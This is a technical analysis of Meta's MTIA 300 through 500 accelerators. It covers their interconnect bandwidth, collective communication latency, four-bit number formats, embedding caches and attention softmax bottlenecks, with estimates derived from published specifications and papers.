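Bland and colleagues found mostly medium and large exchanges in two real training jobs, on 40 and 256 accelerators. They benchmarked three collectives: AllToAll for embeddings, AllReduce for gradients, and AllGather, which gives every chip a copy of every other chip's data. They ran each 100 times to warm up and then 1,000 times for measurement, on up to 128 chips in full racks. Their timings exclude copying instructions to the chip and scheduling by its control core, because other work would usually hide these delays in a real model.

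Within one rack, the fastest collectives reached 940 GB/s. Across 128 chips, AllGather reached 838 GB/s, even though each chip has only 200 GB/s of bandwidth to other racks.

This is because HCCL avoids sending the same data between racks twice. In an AllGather on 128 chips, each chip needs data from the 127 others, 112 of which are in other racks. If it fetched all 112 pieces over the scale-out network, its total bandwidth could not exceed about 227 GB/s. Instead, each chip can fetch one piece from each of the seven other racks and share it with the 15 other chips in its rack, which do the same. Only seven pieces per chip then cross the slower scale-out network, and the other 120 travel inside the rack. At 800 GB/s inside the rack, this scheme can reach at most about 847 GB/s, and the measured result is within about 1% of that.

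This trick does not work for AllToAll, because each chip sends different data to every other chip. With 32 chips in two racks, half of the data has to leave the rack, which limits each chip to 400 GB/s in total. With 128 chips, seven-eighths of the data has to leave, and the limit falls to about 229 GB/s. AllToAll takes up most of the communication time in recommendation training, so the 200 GB/s between racks often matters more for Meta's large jobs than the headline 940 GB/s.

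That headline figure also conflicts with the specifications. Bland and colleagues give 800 GB/s for the scale-up network and 200 GB/s for the scale-out network, a total of 1 TB/s. Sunkad and Baldonado's figure for the Tahan switch agrees with the scale-up number. Meta's August post gives up to 1 TB/s inside the rack plus 200 GB/s between racks, a total of up to 1.2 TB/s. The higher total corresponds to using all twelve interfaces, and the lower one to using ten.

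A collective that stays inside a rack cannot reach 940 GB/s on an 800 GB/s network. Either the test chips had their two spare interfaces connected, or the two scale-out interfaces carried some of the traffic between neighbours. The second seems less likely, because Bland and colleagues say their tests within a rack used only the scale-up network. They also say MTIA 300 has 2.2 times the scale-up bandwidth of Nvidia's H100, which has 450 GB/s in each direction. That works out to about 1 TB/s, which also suggests that the spare interfaces were connected, since 800 GB/s is only 1.8 times the H100's bandwidth.

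Meta has probably run the chip in both configurations. For the deployed system, 800 GB/s is the safer figure because it matches both the wiring that Bland and colleagues describe and the October 2026 account. The 1 TB/s figure is then what the hardware allows with more cables and power.

### Training and communicating at once

Communication barely slows arithmetic on MTIA 300. In a test on 16 chips, Bland and colleagues ran a large matrix multiplication while the message engines performed 100 collectives in a row. The multiplication lost at most about 0.5% of its speed, and the collectives ran about as fast as they did alone. The researchers attribute the small loss to the network interfaces' use of HBM.

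This is good evidence for work limited by the arithmetic units, but weaker evidence for embedding lookups, which depend on memory bandwidth. A chip that sends and receives at 940 GB/s in each direction moves 1.9 TB/s through its memory system, which is nearly a third of the HBM's bandwidth if none of the data stays in the cache. Embedding lookups running at the same time could slow down by much more than 0.5%.

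The result closest to real training comes from Meta's August post. The 40 MTIA 300s that trained the 150-billion-parameter recommendation model spent 3.9 times less time on communication than an "equivalent GPU cluster". Meta does not give the GPU model, the number of GPUs or the network speed in the post. The H100 is the most likely candidate because Meta compares MTIA 300 with it in its ISCA paper on the chip. In that paper's tests of individual collectives, MTIA 300 clearly outperformed the H100 with 16 or more accelerators or with messages over 16 MB.

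Bandwidth alone could explain the 3.9-fold result if the baseline was a cluster of H100s in a common configuration, with eight GPUs per server and one 400-gigabit network card per GPU. In an AllToAll on 40 such GPUs, 80% of the data leaves the server, so the 50 GB/s card limits each GPU to about 63 GB/s in total. The equivalent limit for 40 MTIA 300s in three racks is four to five times as high, between 250 and 300 GB/s, depending on how Meta divides the chips among the racks. Faster links may therefore contribute more to the result than message engines do, and a GPU cluster with faster network cards would narrow the gap.

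The model did not necessarily train 3.9 times as fast, because the speedup depends on how much time chips spent waiting for communication. If they waited 30% of the time on the GPU cluster and all else stayed equal, cutting that wait by a factor of 3.9 would make training 1.29 times as fast. At 50%, training would be 1.59 times as fast. Speeding up communication that GPUs already overlap with other work would bring no gain.

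Meta's engineers ran all these tests, and InfoQ's article repeats their numbers without adding independent ones. Meta does not sell the chip, so outsiders have had little chance to repeat the measurements. The paper does report that the H100 with NCCL tends to be faster than MTIA 300 with HCCL for small messages.

### Small messages and inference

The time for a transfer is a fixed startup delay plus the time the data spends on the network. Bland and colleagues measured the fixed delays on MTIA 300 with a job that copied 4 KB. Once the queue was full, copying the instructions from the host took 17.1 microseconds, which the chip can usually overlap with other work. The markers that coordinate different queues added 3.6 microseconds, the control core 2.9 and the message engine 1.1.

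These last three add up to 7.6 microseconds. At 800 GB/s, the network could carry about 6 MB in that time, so the chip may spend longer preparing any smaller message than sending it. The delay hardly matters for the large exchanges that dominate recommendation training.

When several chips share a language model for inference, each one often stores part of every weight matrix and computes part of every result. The chips then need an AllReduce to combine the parts before they can continue. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and usually needs two AllReduces per layer, or 160 per token. For one user, each AllReduce involves 8,192 numbers, or 16 KB in BF16, which takes 0.02 microseconds to send at 800 GB/s.

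On eight MTIA 300s, reading the model's 140 GB of weights takes about 2.9 milliseconds per token. If each AllReduce took 6 microseconds, communication would add nearly 1 millisecond. Another 7.6 microseconds of scheduling per AllReduce would add 1.2 milliseconds more. These fixed delays would noticeably slow the answer, and more bandwidth would not reduce them. Meta expects messages between chips to become smaller and more frequent as models reason more and handle longer contexts.

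Meta developed several faster paths on MTIA 300, partly to prepare for its later inference chips. The most direct is one-sided communication, in which a processing element writes its own request to an express doorbell and places data in another chip's memory, without a subgraph or a matching receive instruction. A message engine only counts the completed transfers, and the processing element reads that count to check whether its data has arrived. Each request takes about 450 nanoseconds longer than one from a message engine, but a program can calculate and communicate without stopping for the control core.

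Bland and colleagues used this method to write versions of AllReduce and AllToAll that run on the processing elements. Both finished in under 6 microseconds for small messages within one rack. Every chip writes directly to all the others at once, whereas a ring of 16 chips would need 30 transfers one after another. For an AllReduce, this can mean sending the full 16 KB to 15 chips, eight times as much data as in a ring, but that takes only 0.3 microseconds. These versions occupy the processing elements, as NCCL occupies a GPU's cores, so Meta gives up the separation that helps in training to shorten the delay.

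In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing calculation chooses which blocks of weights, or experts, to use for each token. An AllToAll then sends the token's data to the chips that hold those experts. The message sizes are not available until the routing is complete, and if the host waited for them, the chips would sit idle while it compiled and copied the instructions. HCCL lets the host prepare the exchange early, leaving the sizes blank and specifying the memory addresses where the routing program will write them. The message engine then fills in the sizes on the chip.

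A device-triggered collective removes the remaining scheduling delay. The control core starts the collective ahead of time on a separate queue, and the message engine prepares its receives and then watches a location in memory. When the processing elements finish the routing, they write a value there and the exchange begins at once. In one recorded run, an AllToAll was active for 123 microseconds, but it spent most of that time waiting in the background for the routing to finish and delayed the calculation by only 31 microseconds. The trigger and filling in the sizes on the chip work best together, and Bland and colleagues measured them as a pair.

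On the fastest of these paths, most of the delay now comes from the round trip through the network, and according to the paper, further software changes would reduce the delay only a little. Meta revised the message engines for MTIA 400, and according to ServeTheHome, it also raised the scale-up bandwidth to 1.2 TB/s.

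## MTIA 400: two compute chiplets and four-bit arithmetic

MTIA 300 has little compute relative to its memory and network bandwidth, which suits recommendation training but not large language models. MTIA 400 has about five times the peak compute. ServeTheHome describes it as a return to inference chips, but the specifications in Wccftech list its workload as "General", and it supports a number format for training. heise online's *Meta's AI accelerators to overtake Nvidia & Co. in 2027* calls it Meta's last general-purpose accelerator before the company shifts its designs towards generative AI inference.

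| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute chiplets | 1 | 2 |
| Processing elements | 72 | 96 |
| Peak BF16 | 0.56 PFLOPS | 3 PFLOPS |
| Peak MX8 | 1.2 PFLOPS | 6 PFLOPS |
| Peak MX4 | Not supported | 12 PFLOPS |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6.12 TB/s | 9.2 TB/s |
| Scale-up domain | 16 chips | 72 chips |
| Scale-up bandwidth per chip | 0.8 to 1 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s |
| Scale-out bandwidth per chip | 200 GB/s | 100 GB/s |
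| TDP | 800 W | 1,200 W |

### The package and the SoC chiplet

Meta showed the package at Hot Chips in August 2026. Two compute chiplets sit in the middle with eight stacks of HBM3E beside them. Two network chiplets run along the bottom, and a system-on-chip (SoC) chiplet at the top connects the accelerator to its host CPU.

MTIA 400's specifications fit eight memory stacks better than the four that heise online counted in March. Eight stacks would hold 36 GB each, the same as on MTIA 300, while four would need to hold 72 GB each, more than HBM3E stacks offer. Heise suggested that six other pieces of silicon in Meta's picture were there just to stabilize the package.

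The SoC chiplet contains the PCIe Gen6 interface and, according to heise online, several RISC-V cores that control the whole accelerator. On MTIA 300, the compute chiplet handled both the host connection and control. Moving these functions to a separate chiplet saves space, because the package needs only one interface and one set of control cores, and two identical compute chiplets would duplicate them. It also lets Meta redesign the compute chiplets without changing the host connection. For example, MTIA 500 will have four smaller compute chiplets but still a single SoC chiplet.

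Meta kept the memory controllers on the compute chiplets, which avoids an extra crossing between chiplets on each memory access. However, Meta may have to change the compute silicon when it adopts a new type of HBM. This is a small drawback as long as Meta revises the compute chiplets in every generation anyway.

Most of the gain in memory bandwidth comes from two more stacks, and the rest from faster connections. In March, ServeTheHome's *Meta Outlines New MTIA Accelerator Roadmap for its Next-Gen AI Compute Mix* gave the bandwidth as 9.2 TB/s, as did Wccftech. In August, ServeTheHome reported 9.4 TB/s from the Hot Chips talk, a 2% difference that hardly affects any comparison. With 1,024 data connections per stack, the March figure works out to 9.0 gigabits per second per connection and the August figure to 9.2, so Meta may have settled on a slightly higher memory speed.

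### Five times the throughput from a third more elements

Meta says the chip has "400% higher FP8 FLOPS" than MTIA 300, which means five times as many. A second compute chiplet would only double the throughput, so each chiplet must also be 2.5 times as fast as its predecessor.

The number of processing elements does not explain this, because each chiplet has fewer of them. ServeTheHome describes an 8×6 grid on the compute chiplet, plus a spare row. That makes 48 working elements per chiplet and 96 in the package, only a third more than MTIA 300's 72. Dividing the eight-bit peaks by the number of elements gives

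MTIA 300: 1.2 PFLOPS ÷ 72 = 16.7 TFLOPS per element

MTIA 400: 6 PFLOPS ÷ 96 = 62.5 TFLOPS per element

Each element is therefore 3.75 times as fast, and increasing the number of elements from 72 to 96 makes the total throughput 5 times as high (3.75 × 96/72 = 5). In BF16, throughput per element rises from 7.82 to 31.25 TFLOPS, a factor of almost exactly four.

The extra speed comes from the dot product engine, the part of the element that multiplies matrices. It is an array of small circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total every clock cycle. According to ServeTheHome, Meta made this array denser.

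We can estimate the size of the increase from the clock speed of MTIA 300's message engines. Sixteen of them handle 96 bytes per cycle each and 2.8 TB/s together, which implies a clock of about 1.8 GHz. If the processing elements run at a similar speed, each element's 7.82 TFLOPS is a little over 4,000 operations per cycle. Each multiplier circuit does two operations per cycle, so an MTIA 300 element probably has 2,048 of them for BF16. At the same clock speed, an MTIA 400 element would need 8,192. Larger arrays take up more silicon, which would explain why each chiplet fits only 48 elements.

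One large array is more efficient than several small ones because it uses each input more times. In a 32 × 32 array of circuits, each number from one matrix can feed a whole row and each number from the other can feed a whole column, so 64 inputs supply 1,024 circuits. A 64 × 64 array has four times as many circuits but needs only twice as many inputs.

Supplying the elements with data is still harder than on MTIA 300. In the earlier example, an element took 0.54 microseconds to multiply two tiles of 128 × 128 BF16 numbers. An MTIA 400 element takes 0.13 microseconds, so it needs a new pair four times as often. If the elements in each chiplet share tiles along their rows and columns, and each chiplet fetches its own tiles, the traffic from memory rises from 1.1 TB/s to 6.8 TB/s, about three-quarters of the HBM's bandwidth. Tiles of 256 × 256 would halve the traffic, but they would take up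 768 KB of each element's local memory instead of 192 KB. The shared on-chip cache can also serve some of the reads.

The smaller grid shortens the longest route through a chiplet's mesh network from 16 steps to 12. ServeTheHome also mentions congestion controls such as leaky buckets, which release data at a steady rate even when it arrives in bursts, so one busy element does not block routes that others use.

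### MX4 and a square block for training

MTIA 400 is the first chip in the family to support 4-bit arithmetic. Its peak throughput doubles each time the width of the number format halves, from 3 PFLOPS in BF16 to 6 in MX8 and 12 in MX4. Wiring that delivers one 16-bit number per cycle can deliver two 8-bit numbers or four 4-bit numbers. Multipliers for shorter numbers are also much smaller because they handle fewer digits.

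MX4 also saves memory. If nothing else is in memory, 288 GB holds about 280 billion weights in MX8 or 540 billion in MX4, including their shared scale factors. Meta says the chip supports "enhanced versions" of both formats but does not explain the enhancements. heise online says MX4 is the Open Compute Project's four-bit format.

For training, the chip has an additional eight-bit format in which each block of 16 × 16 numbers shares one scale. ServeTheHome's report does not explain why the blocks are square, but the likely reason is that training multiplies the inputs by each weight matrix in the forward pass, then multiplies the gradients by the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped in the backward pass.

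Suppose the forward pass adds up products along the rows of a 32-by-32 piece of the matrix. In ordinary MX8, each row of 32 numbers has one scale, which the hardware applies once, after the sum. The backward pass adds up products down the columns, where each of the 32 numbers has a different scale, so the hardware must apply the scales before adding.

The usual solution is to convert the original weights a second time, with blocks that run down the columns. This takes time, and the chip must either store the second copy in memory or repeat the conversion whenever it needs one. The two versions also round some weights differently, so the backward pass calculates gradients for a slightly different matrix than the forward pass used.

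Square blocks avoid the problem. The same 32 × 32 piece contains four 16 × 16 blocks, each with a single scale, so 16 neighbouring numbers in a block share that scale whether they lie along a row or down a column. One version of the weights therefore works in both passes.

The disadvantage is that one unusually large number now affects the scale of 255 others instead of 31. Eight-bit numbers can tolerate this because they cover a wide range. In the FP8 variant with four exponent bits, the largest value is about 230,000 times the smallest positive one, so only extremely small weights round to zero. In the four-bit format, the largest value is 12 times the smallest positive one, so far more of the numbers in a block of 256 would round to zero.

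### Embedding caches and the gather operation

Meta kept MTIA 400 suitable for recommendation models, whose embedding tables can be much larger than the chip's memory. Meta (2026) reports that the embeddings in GEM, its foundation model for advertising, have trillions of parameters. One trillion parameters in BF16 take up 2 TB, which would fill the HBM of seven MTIA 400s.

The host CPU has cheaper memory that can hold such tables. The Next Platform noted in earlier coverage of Meta's hardware that the host's memory size and the speed of its connection to the accelerator matter more for recommendation models than for language models. MTIA 400 has two types of embedding cache. ServeTheHome explains only one, the host embedding cache, which keeps the most frequently used parts of the tables close to the accelerator.

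The name suggests that the full tables stay in the host's memory. In a cache of this kind, the chip checks whether it already has the row it needs. If not, it fetches the row from the host over PCIe and stores it in place of one it has used less. This works because a few popular posts appear in a large share of lookups, while most rows are rarely needed.

The cache has to catch nearly all lookups to be fast, though. A 16-lane PCIe Gen6 connection carries at most 128 GB/s in each direction, about one-seventieth of the HBM's bandwidth. If a fraction *m* of the lookups miss the cache, the total rate of lookups cannot exceed 128/*m* GB/s:

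| Lookups that miss the cache | Highest total rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 256 GB/s |
| 10% | 1.3 TB/s |
| 1.4% | 9.1 TB/s |

If the hit rate were 40 to 60%, like that of MTIA 200's SRAM, MTIA 400's lookups would be little faster than lookups in MTIA 200's DRAM. The cached rows therefore probably occupy a large part of the HBM. Training is more demanding, because the chip also changes the rows and has to write them back to the host before discarding them.

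The gather operation speeds up reading numbers from scattered positions in memory, which many steps in these models require. Processors are fastest at reading numbers that lie next to each other. If a program needs entries 7, 3 and 912 of a list, an ordinary processor core may need a separate instruction for each one. MTIA 400's special function unit can collect 64 numbers from different positions in a single clock cycle. Language models can also use this, for instance to collect the tokens that a mixture-of-experts model has assigned to the same expert.

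### The 72-chip scale-up domain

Four MTIA 400s share a tray, and 18 trays make up a scale-up domain of 72 chips. Each chip has twelve 800-gigabit Ethernet links, as many as MTIA 300. All twelve now serve the scale-up network, giving each chip 1.2 TB/s of bandwidth. The links run through a backplane at the rear of the rack to a set of switches, so any chip can reach any other without passing data through a third chip. At full speed, the 72 chips together send 691 terabits per second, 13.5 times the capacity of one of the Tahan switches that Meta built for MTIA 300.

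The domain holds 20.7 TB of HBM, six times as much as 16 MTIA 300s. Meta also upgraded the message engines, though ServeTheHome lists only components that MTIA 300's engines already had. Since the older engines could already add up data faster than 1.2 TB/s, shorter startup delays would help more than higher throughput, especially for the small messages sent during inference.

Traffic to other racks goes through a PCIe switch at 100 GB/s per chip, half of MTIA 300's scale-out bandwidth. Meta had eliminated this indirect route over PCIe in MTIA 300.

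The change helps or hurts recommendation training depending on the size of the job. The table applies the earlier AllToAll calculation to both chips. If the job fits in one rack, scale-up bandwidth is the limit.

| Chips in the job | MTIA 300 limit | MTIA 400 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 267 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s |
| 144 | 225 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
| 288 | 212 GB/s | 133 GB/s |

The 40-accelerator job that Bland and colleagues studied would fit within one MTIA 400 domain and could exchange embeddings several times as fast as on MTIA 300. Their 256-chip job would need four racks and could exchange embeddings more slowly than on MTIA 300. Because MTIA 400 has more compute per chip, Meta could use fewer chips for the same job. It could also keep a full copy of the embedding tables in every rack, so lookups stay local and the racks exchange only updates.

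### Mixture-of-experts models on 72 chips

A mixture-of-experts model benefits more clearly from a large domain. With 72 chips on the fast network, engineers can put fewer experts on each chip, so each chip has fewer weights to store and read.

The table compares domains of 16 and 72 chips using an invented example. A layer has 288 experts and uses eight for each token, and every chip is generating text for 64 users.

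| | 16 chips | 72 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Experts stored on each chip | 18 | 4 |
| Tokens processed together | 1,024 | 4,608 |
| Average tokens per expert | 28 | 128 |
| Operations per byte of expert weights in MX4 | 107 | 482 |

Each chip handles 512 token-expert pairs in both cases, so it does the same amount of arithmetic, but in the larger domain it reads four experts from memory instead of 18. MTIA 400 needs about 1,300 operations per byte to reach its MX4 peak, so memory bandwidth still limits the work, and reading fewer experts makes it 4.5 times as fast. Storing fewer weights on each chip also leaves more memory for users' key-value caches.

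The fast network matters because the chips exchange so much data. If each token's data consists of 8,192 numbers, and the chips send each number in eight bits and return results in 16, every chip sends or returns about 12.6 MB per layer. That takes 10 microseconds at the fast network's 1.2 TB/s and 126 microseconds at the scale-out network's 100 GB/s. Over 60 layers, the transfers for each token of the answer take 0.6 milliseconds on the fast network and 7.5 milliseconds on the scale-out network, excluding startup delays.

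Larger domains also have drawbacks. Some experts receive more tokens than others, and the other 71 chips may have to wait while a chip with a busy expert processes its tokens. One failed chip can also interrupt a model that depends on all 72, unless the operator keeps spare chips or extra copies of the experts.

### The comparison with MTIA 200 and the lack of measured results

At Hot Chips, Meta compared MTIA 400 with MTIA 200, its previous inference chip. According to ServeTheHome, the new chip has over 15 times the FP16 compute, 46 times the DRAM bandwidth and five times the SRAM bandwidth. The compute and DRAM multiples are consistent with the specifications, since 3 PFLOPS is 17 times MTIA 200's 177 TFLOPS and 9.4 TB/s is 46 times its 204.8 GB/s.

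MTIA 200 has a TDP of 85 W, a fourteenth of MTIA 400's, so 16-bit compute per watt has risen only about 1.2-fold. Bandwidth per watt has risen more than threefold. The gap in compute is also smaller between servers than between chips. Twenty-four MTIA 200s together deliver 4.2 PFLOPS, and a tray of four MTIA 400s delivers 12 PFLOPS.

MTIA 400's SRAM bandwidth is five times MTIA 200's 2.7 TB/s, or 13.5 TB/s, which is only 1.4 times the bandwidth of its HBM. On MTIA 200, SRAM had 13 times the bandwidth of off-chip memory, so a model that outgrows the SRAM should slow down much less on MTIA 400.

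All the published performance figures for MTIA 400 are peaks. Meta released no results for any model when it announced the end of laboratory testing in March, and the figures in its August talk were also specifications. In the matrix test by Bland and colleagues, MTIA 300 reached perhaps a third of its BF16 peak. MTIA 400 has over five times that peak but only 1.5 times the memory bandwidth, so its software will have to reuse data much more to reach the same fraction of its peak. The public evidence for Meta's description of the chip as "competitive with leading commercial products" is therefore limited to peak figures.

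## MTIA 450 and 500: designs for generative AI inference

Meta designed MTIA 450 for generative AI inference. Decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, so Meta focused most of the improvements on memory and four-bit arithmetic. The specifications below come from The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs*.

| | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
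| Peak BF16 | 3 PFLOPS | 3.5 PFLOPS | 5 PFLOPS |
| Peak MX8 | 6 PFLOPS | 7 PFLOPS | 10 PFLOPS |
| Peak MX4 | 12 PFLOPS | 21 PFLOPS | 30 PFLOPS |
| HBM bandwidth | 9.2 TB/s | 18.4 TB/s | 27.6 TB/s |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 288 GB | 384 to 512 GB |
| TDP | 1,200 W | 1,400 W | 1,700 W |

MTIA 450's peak throughput in BF16 and MX8 is only 17% higher than MTIA 400's. Its TDP is also 17% higher, so throughput per watt in these formats is unchanged. MX4 throughput per watt rises by half, and bandwidth per watt rises by 71%.

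### Twice the memory bandwidth

MTIA 450 can read its entire memory in 16 milliseconds, half the time MTIA 400 needs. It can therefore serve the same number of long conversations faster, but it cannot hold more of them at once because it has the same memory capacity as MTIA 400 for storing users' key-value caches.

Meta has not named the type of HBM or the number of stacks. If the chip kept MTIA 400's eight stacks and 1,024 data connections per stack, each connection would have to carry 18 gigabits per second, twice as much as in MTIA 400. Sixteen of MTIA 400's stacks would supply the bandwidth, but they would hold 576 GB, more than the chip has. Meta most likely used a newer kind of memory with more connections per stack, which would also have required new memory controllers on the compute chiplets.

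### Four-bit arithmetic for feed-forward layers

Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward network multiplies each token's numbers by large weight matrices, with an activation function in between. In Llama 3 70B, these networks hold about 80% of the weights. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are feed-forward networks, and Meta says it raised MX4 throughput by 75% to speed them up.

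The extra FLOPS help only if enough tokens share each weight. The earlier example of 288 experts on 72 chips, with an average of 128 tokens per expert, gave 482 operations per byte. MTIA 450 needs about 1,140 operations per byte to reach its MX4 peak. The doubled bandwidth would therefore double the speed of that workload, and the extra FLOPS would not increase it further.

The balance changes at about 300 tokens per expert, or 150 users per chip. Prefill easily exceeds this. If the 72 chips process sixteen 4,000-token prompts together, each expert receives about 1,800 tokens. Meta's 75% gain therefore mostly helps prefill and very busy servers.

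MX4 is 75% faster on MTIA 450 than on MTIA 400. Every format became 17% faster, which a higher clock speed or more processing elements could explain, and MX4 alone became another 50% faster (1.17 × 1.5 = 1.75). MX4 therefore runs six times as fast as BF16 on MTIA 450, compared with four times on MTIA 400.

Four-bit multipliers are small enough to make this possible. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the number of significant digits in one input times the number in the other. BF16 has eight significant binary digits, so a BF16 multiplier combines 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of digits. MX4 has two, which makes four pairs. On that measure alone, sixteen MX4 multipliers take up about as much space as one BF16 multiplier.

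Supplying the multipliers with numbers is harder. MTIA 400's 4-bit throughput is four times its 16-bit throughput, which matches wiring that carries either one 16-bit number or four 4-bit numbers. At a ratio of six, the matrix engine needs 50% more inputs unless it reuses each one more. One way to increase reuse is to make a square array of multipliers 50% longer along one side, which takes only 25% more inputs because the other side needs no more than before. Meta has not published the layout it chose.

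### The softmax bottleneck in attention

Attention contains arithmetic that a faster matrix engine cannot speed up. For every token, the model calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, which gives a score for each. It then takes an average of their values in which higher scores count for more. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), which adapts attention on Nvidia GPUs to four-bit numbers, gives the calculation as

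S = QKᵀ/√d,  P = softmax(S),  O = PV

where Q, K and V are matrices of queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It subtracts the row's highest score from every score, takes the exponential of each result, and divides by the sum of the exponentials. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.37 and 0.14, and then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

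A model runs many copies of this calculation, called heads, side by side. A prompt of 32,000 tokens has about a billion scores per head, far too many to keep on the chip. FlashAttention, a widely used algorithm, avoids writing them out to HBM by working in tiles:

1. The matrix engine multiplies a tile of 128 queries by 128 keys, which gives 128 × 128 scores.
2. Slower, more general units find the highest score in each row, subtract it, and calculate the exponentials and their sum.
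3. The matrix engine multiplies the exponentials by the 128 values and adds the result to a running total.
4. If a later tile contains a higher score, the chip rescales the running total to match. After the last tile, it divides by the accumulated sum.

The chip therefore alternates between matrix products and softmax. It can overlap the two by processing one tile in the matrix engine while another goes through softmax, but even with perfect overlap, the slower stage limits throughput.

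Meta has not published how many exponentials its chips calculate per second, but figures for Nvidia's B200 GPU show the problem. If each query, key and value has 128 numbers, the two matrix products for a tile take

2 × (2 × 128 × 128 × 128) = 8.4 million operations

and softmax takes 128 × 128 = 16,384 exponentials, so there are 512 matrix operations for every exponential. According to *FLAMIA* (2026), which presents software for training with low-precision attention, the exponentials take 1,024 clock cycles on one of the B200's multiprocessors. The same multiprocessor performs 8,192 BF16 matrix operations per cycle, so the matrix products also take 1,024 cycles. The two stages are exactly in balance at 16 bits. With shorter numbers, they are not:

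| Number format | Matrix products (cycles) | Exponentials (cycles) | Time per tile with perfect overlap | The same, with exponentials twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 8-bit | 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 4-bit | 256 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 512 |

Four-bit arithmetic makes the matrix products four times as fast but leaves the time per tile unchanged. This count makes the chip look better than it is, because it omits the time softmax spends finding maxima, adding up sums and rescaling totals. The imbalance grew with Nvidia's B200 generation, when matrix engines doubled in speed while the exponential units improved more slowly, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

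MTIA 450's six-to-one ratio makes the problem worse. To keep up with 21 PFLOPS of MX4 arithmetic, its other units would need to compute about 41 trillion exponentials per second, roughly nine times what a B200 can do in hardware.

GPU programmers have worked around the limit in software. *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026) describes how FlashAttention-4, the latest version of the algorithm, calculates some of the exponentials on the units for ordinary arithmetic. GPUs compute exponentials as powers of two, and a power such as 2^−2.3 can be split into 2^−3 × 2^0.7. Multiplying by 2^−3 only changes the exponent field of a floating-point number, and a short polynomial approximates 2^0.7 as about 1.62, so the result is 1.62/8, or 0.20. This reduces the load on the exponential unit but uses other arithmetic capacity.

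Faster hardware is the cleaner solution. Nvidia's B300 computes exponentials at twice the rate of its predecessor, the B200. On the B300, *FLAMIA* turns off the polynomial in one of its eight-bit modes because using it would be slower. The B300 can also find the highest score in each row while loading the scores, which saves a separate pass over them.

Meta says MTIA 450 has hardware acceleration for attention and feed-forward layers, which relieves "Softmax and FlashAttention bottlenecks" among other things, but it has not described the circuits. They could calculate exponentials faster, handle the searches for maxima and the rescaling, or do both.

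Feed-forward layers need this help less. In Llama 3 70B, a feed-forward network performs about 49,000 matrix operations for each number passed through the activation function, almost 100 times as many as attention performs per exponential. However, the chip also has to convert results into short formats and collect the tokens for each expert, and hardware could speed up either task.

Decode also needs less softmax throughput than prefill, because memory bandwidth limits it first. In Llama 3 70B, eight heads share each cached key and value. With an eight-bit cache, MTIA 450 can read keys and values fast enough for only about 0.6 trillion exponentials per second. In DeepSeek-V3, 128 heads share one compressed cache, so each byte read requires far more arithmetic, and the same bandwidth would require 4 trillion exponentials per second. The attention hardware should therefore help most with prefill,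 and with decode in models that compress their caches heavily.

### Mixed precision and custom data types

Engineers often want different formats for weights and for activations, the intermediate results passed between layers. Four-bit weights speed up decode, but eight bits are safer for activations, which are more likely to include a few very large values that MX4 handles poorly.

Many matrix engines accept only one format at a time, so a program has to expand each four-bit weight to eight bits before the multiplication. This requires an extra pass through the slower non-matrix units. At 18.4 TB/s, MTIA 450 can read about 35 trillion MX4 weights per second. Even at one operation per weight, converting them all would take as much non-matrix arithmetic as an entire MTIA 300 can perform. The conversion could easily cancel out the time saved by reading shorter weights.

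MTIA 450 can multiply numbers in different low-precision formats without this software step. The block scales make the calculation simple. For example, the weights 3/128 and −1/128 can share the scale 1/128, which leaves the four-bit numbers 3 and −1. The activations 5 and 13 can share the scale 1/4, which leaves the eight-bit numbers 20 and 52. The matrix engine calculates

3 × 20 + (−1) × 52 = 8

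and then multiplies by both scales to get 8 × 1/128 × 1/4 = 1/64. FP8 can represent every value of the four-bit format exactly, so the engine can widen the weights on the way in without any rounding.

XPU.pub describes the chip as mixing formats "with a discrete conversion step", the opposite of Meta's account and probably a slip for "without".

Meta does not give the speed of arithmetic that mixes four-bit weights with eight-bit activations. If the engine processes the weights as eight-bit numbers, it will run at the MX8 rate of 7 PFLOPS, a third of the MX4 peak. That would not slow decode as long as memory is the limit, but in prefill a model that needs eight-bit activations would miss most of the extra FLOPS that MX4 provides.

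GPUs have a similar capability. *MpFA* (2026) runs attention on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200, with four-bit queries and keys and eight-bit values. The matrix units apply the block scales during the multiplication.

In attention, the chip also has to convert the softmax results to a low-bit format before the second matrix product, which adds work to what is already the slowest stage. *FLAMIA* reduces this work by finding the highest score in each group of 32 before taking exponentials. The program derives the group's scale from that score and subtracts it from the exponents in advance, which avoids dividing every result by the scale afterwards. This was the largest single improvement in its four-bit forward pass.

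Four-bit attention falls well short of its theoretical speed on GPUs, even with careful software. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* reached at most 2.13 times the speed of BF16 in the forward pass, on matrix sizes that suited the hardware. It did this by replacing the exponential with a linear formula, which works because the four-bit format has so few possible values. The main remaining obstacle was the small on-chip memory that holds the matrix units' results, which limited how much of the work could overlap. MTIA's processing elements also have limited local memory, so faster exponentials alone may not bring attention close to 21 PFLOPS.

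Meta also designed custom data types for MTIA 450. Meta says they preserve model quality and increase FLOPS while adding little chip area, but it has not published their definitions or any accuracy tests.

A more precise scale is one known way to improve on MX4. In the earlier example, the scale had to be a power of two, so 0.05 became 6.4, which the format cut to 6. A scale that could also take values between powers of two could bring the largest number in the block much closer to 6 and reduce the error. Nvidia's four-bit format uses such a scale. It also uses blocks of 16 numbers, which raises storage from MX4's 4.25 bits per number to 4.5. It is unknown whether Meta made similar choices.

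### First tests of MTIA 450

Meta received its first 12 MTIA 450 chips on 1 September 2026, according to *Meta's New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The chips performed within 2 to 3% of Meta's simulations in early tests, and engineers ran models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba on them.

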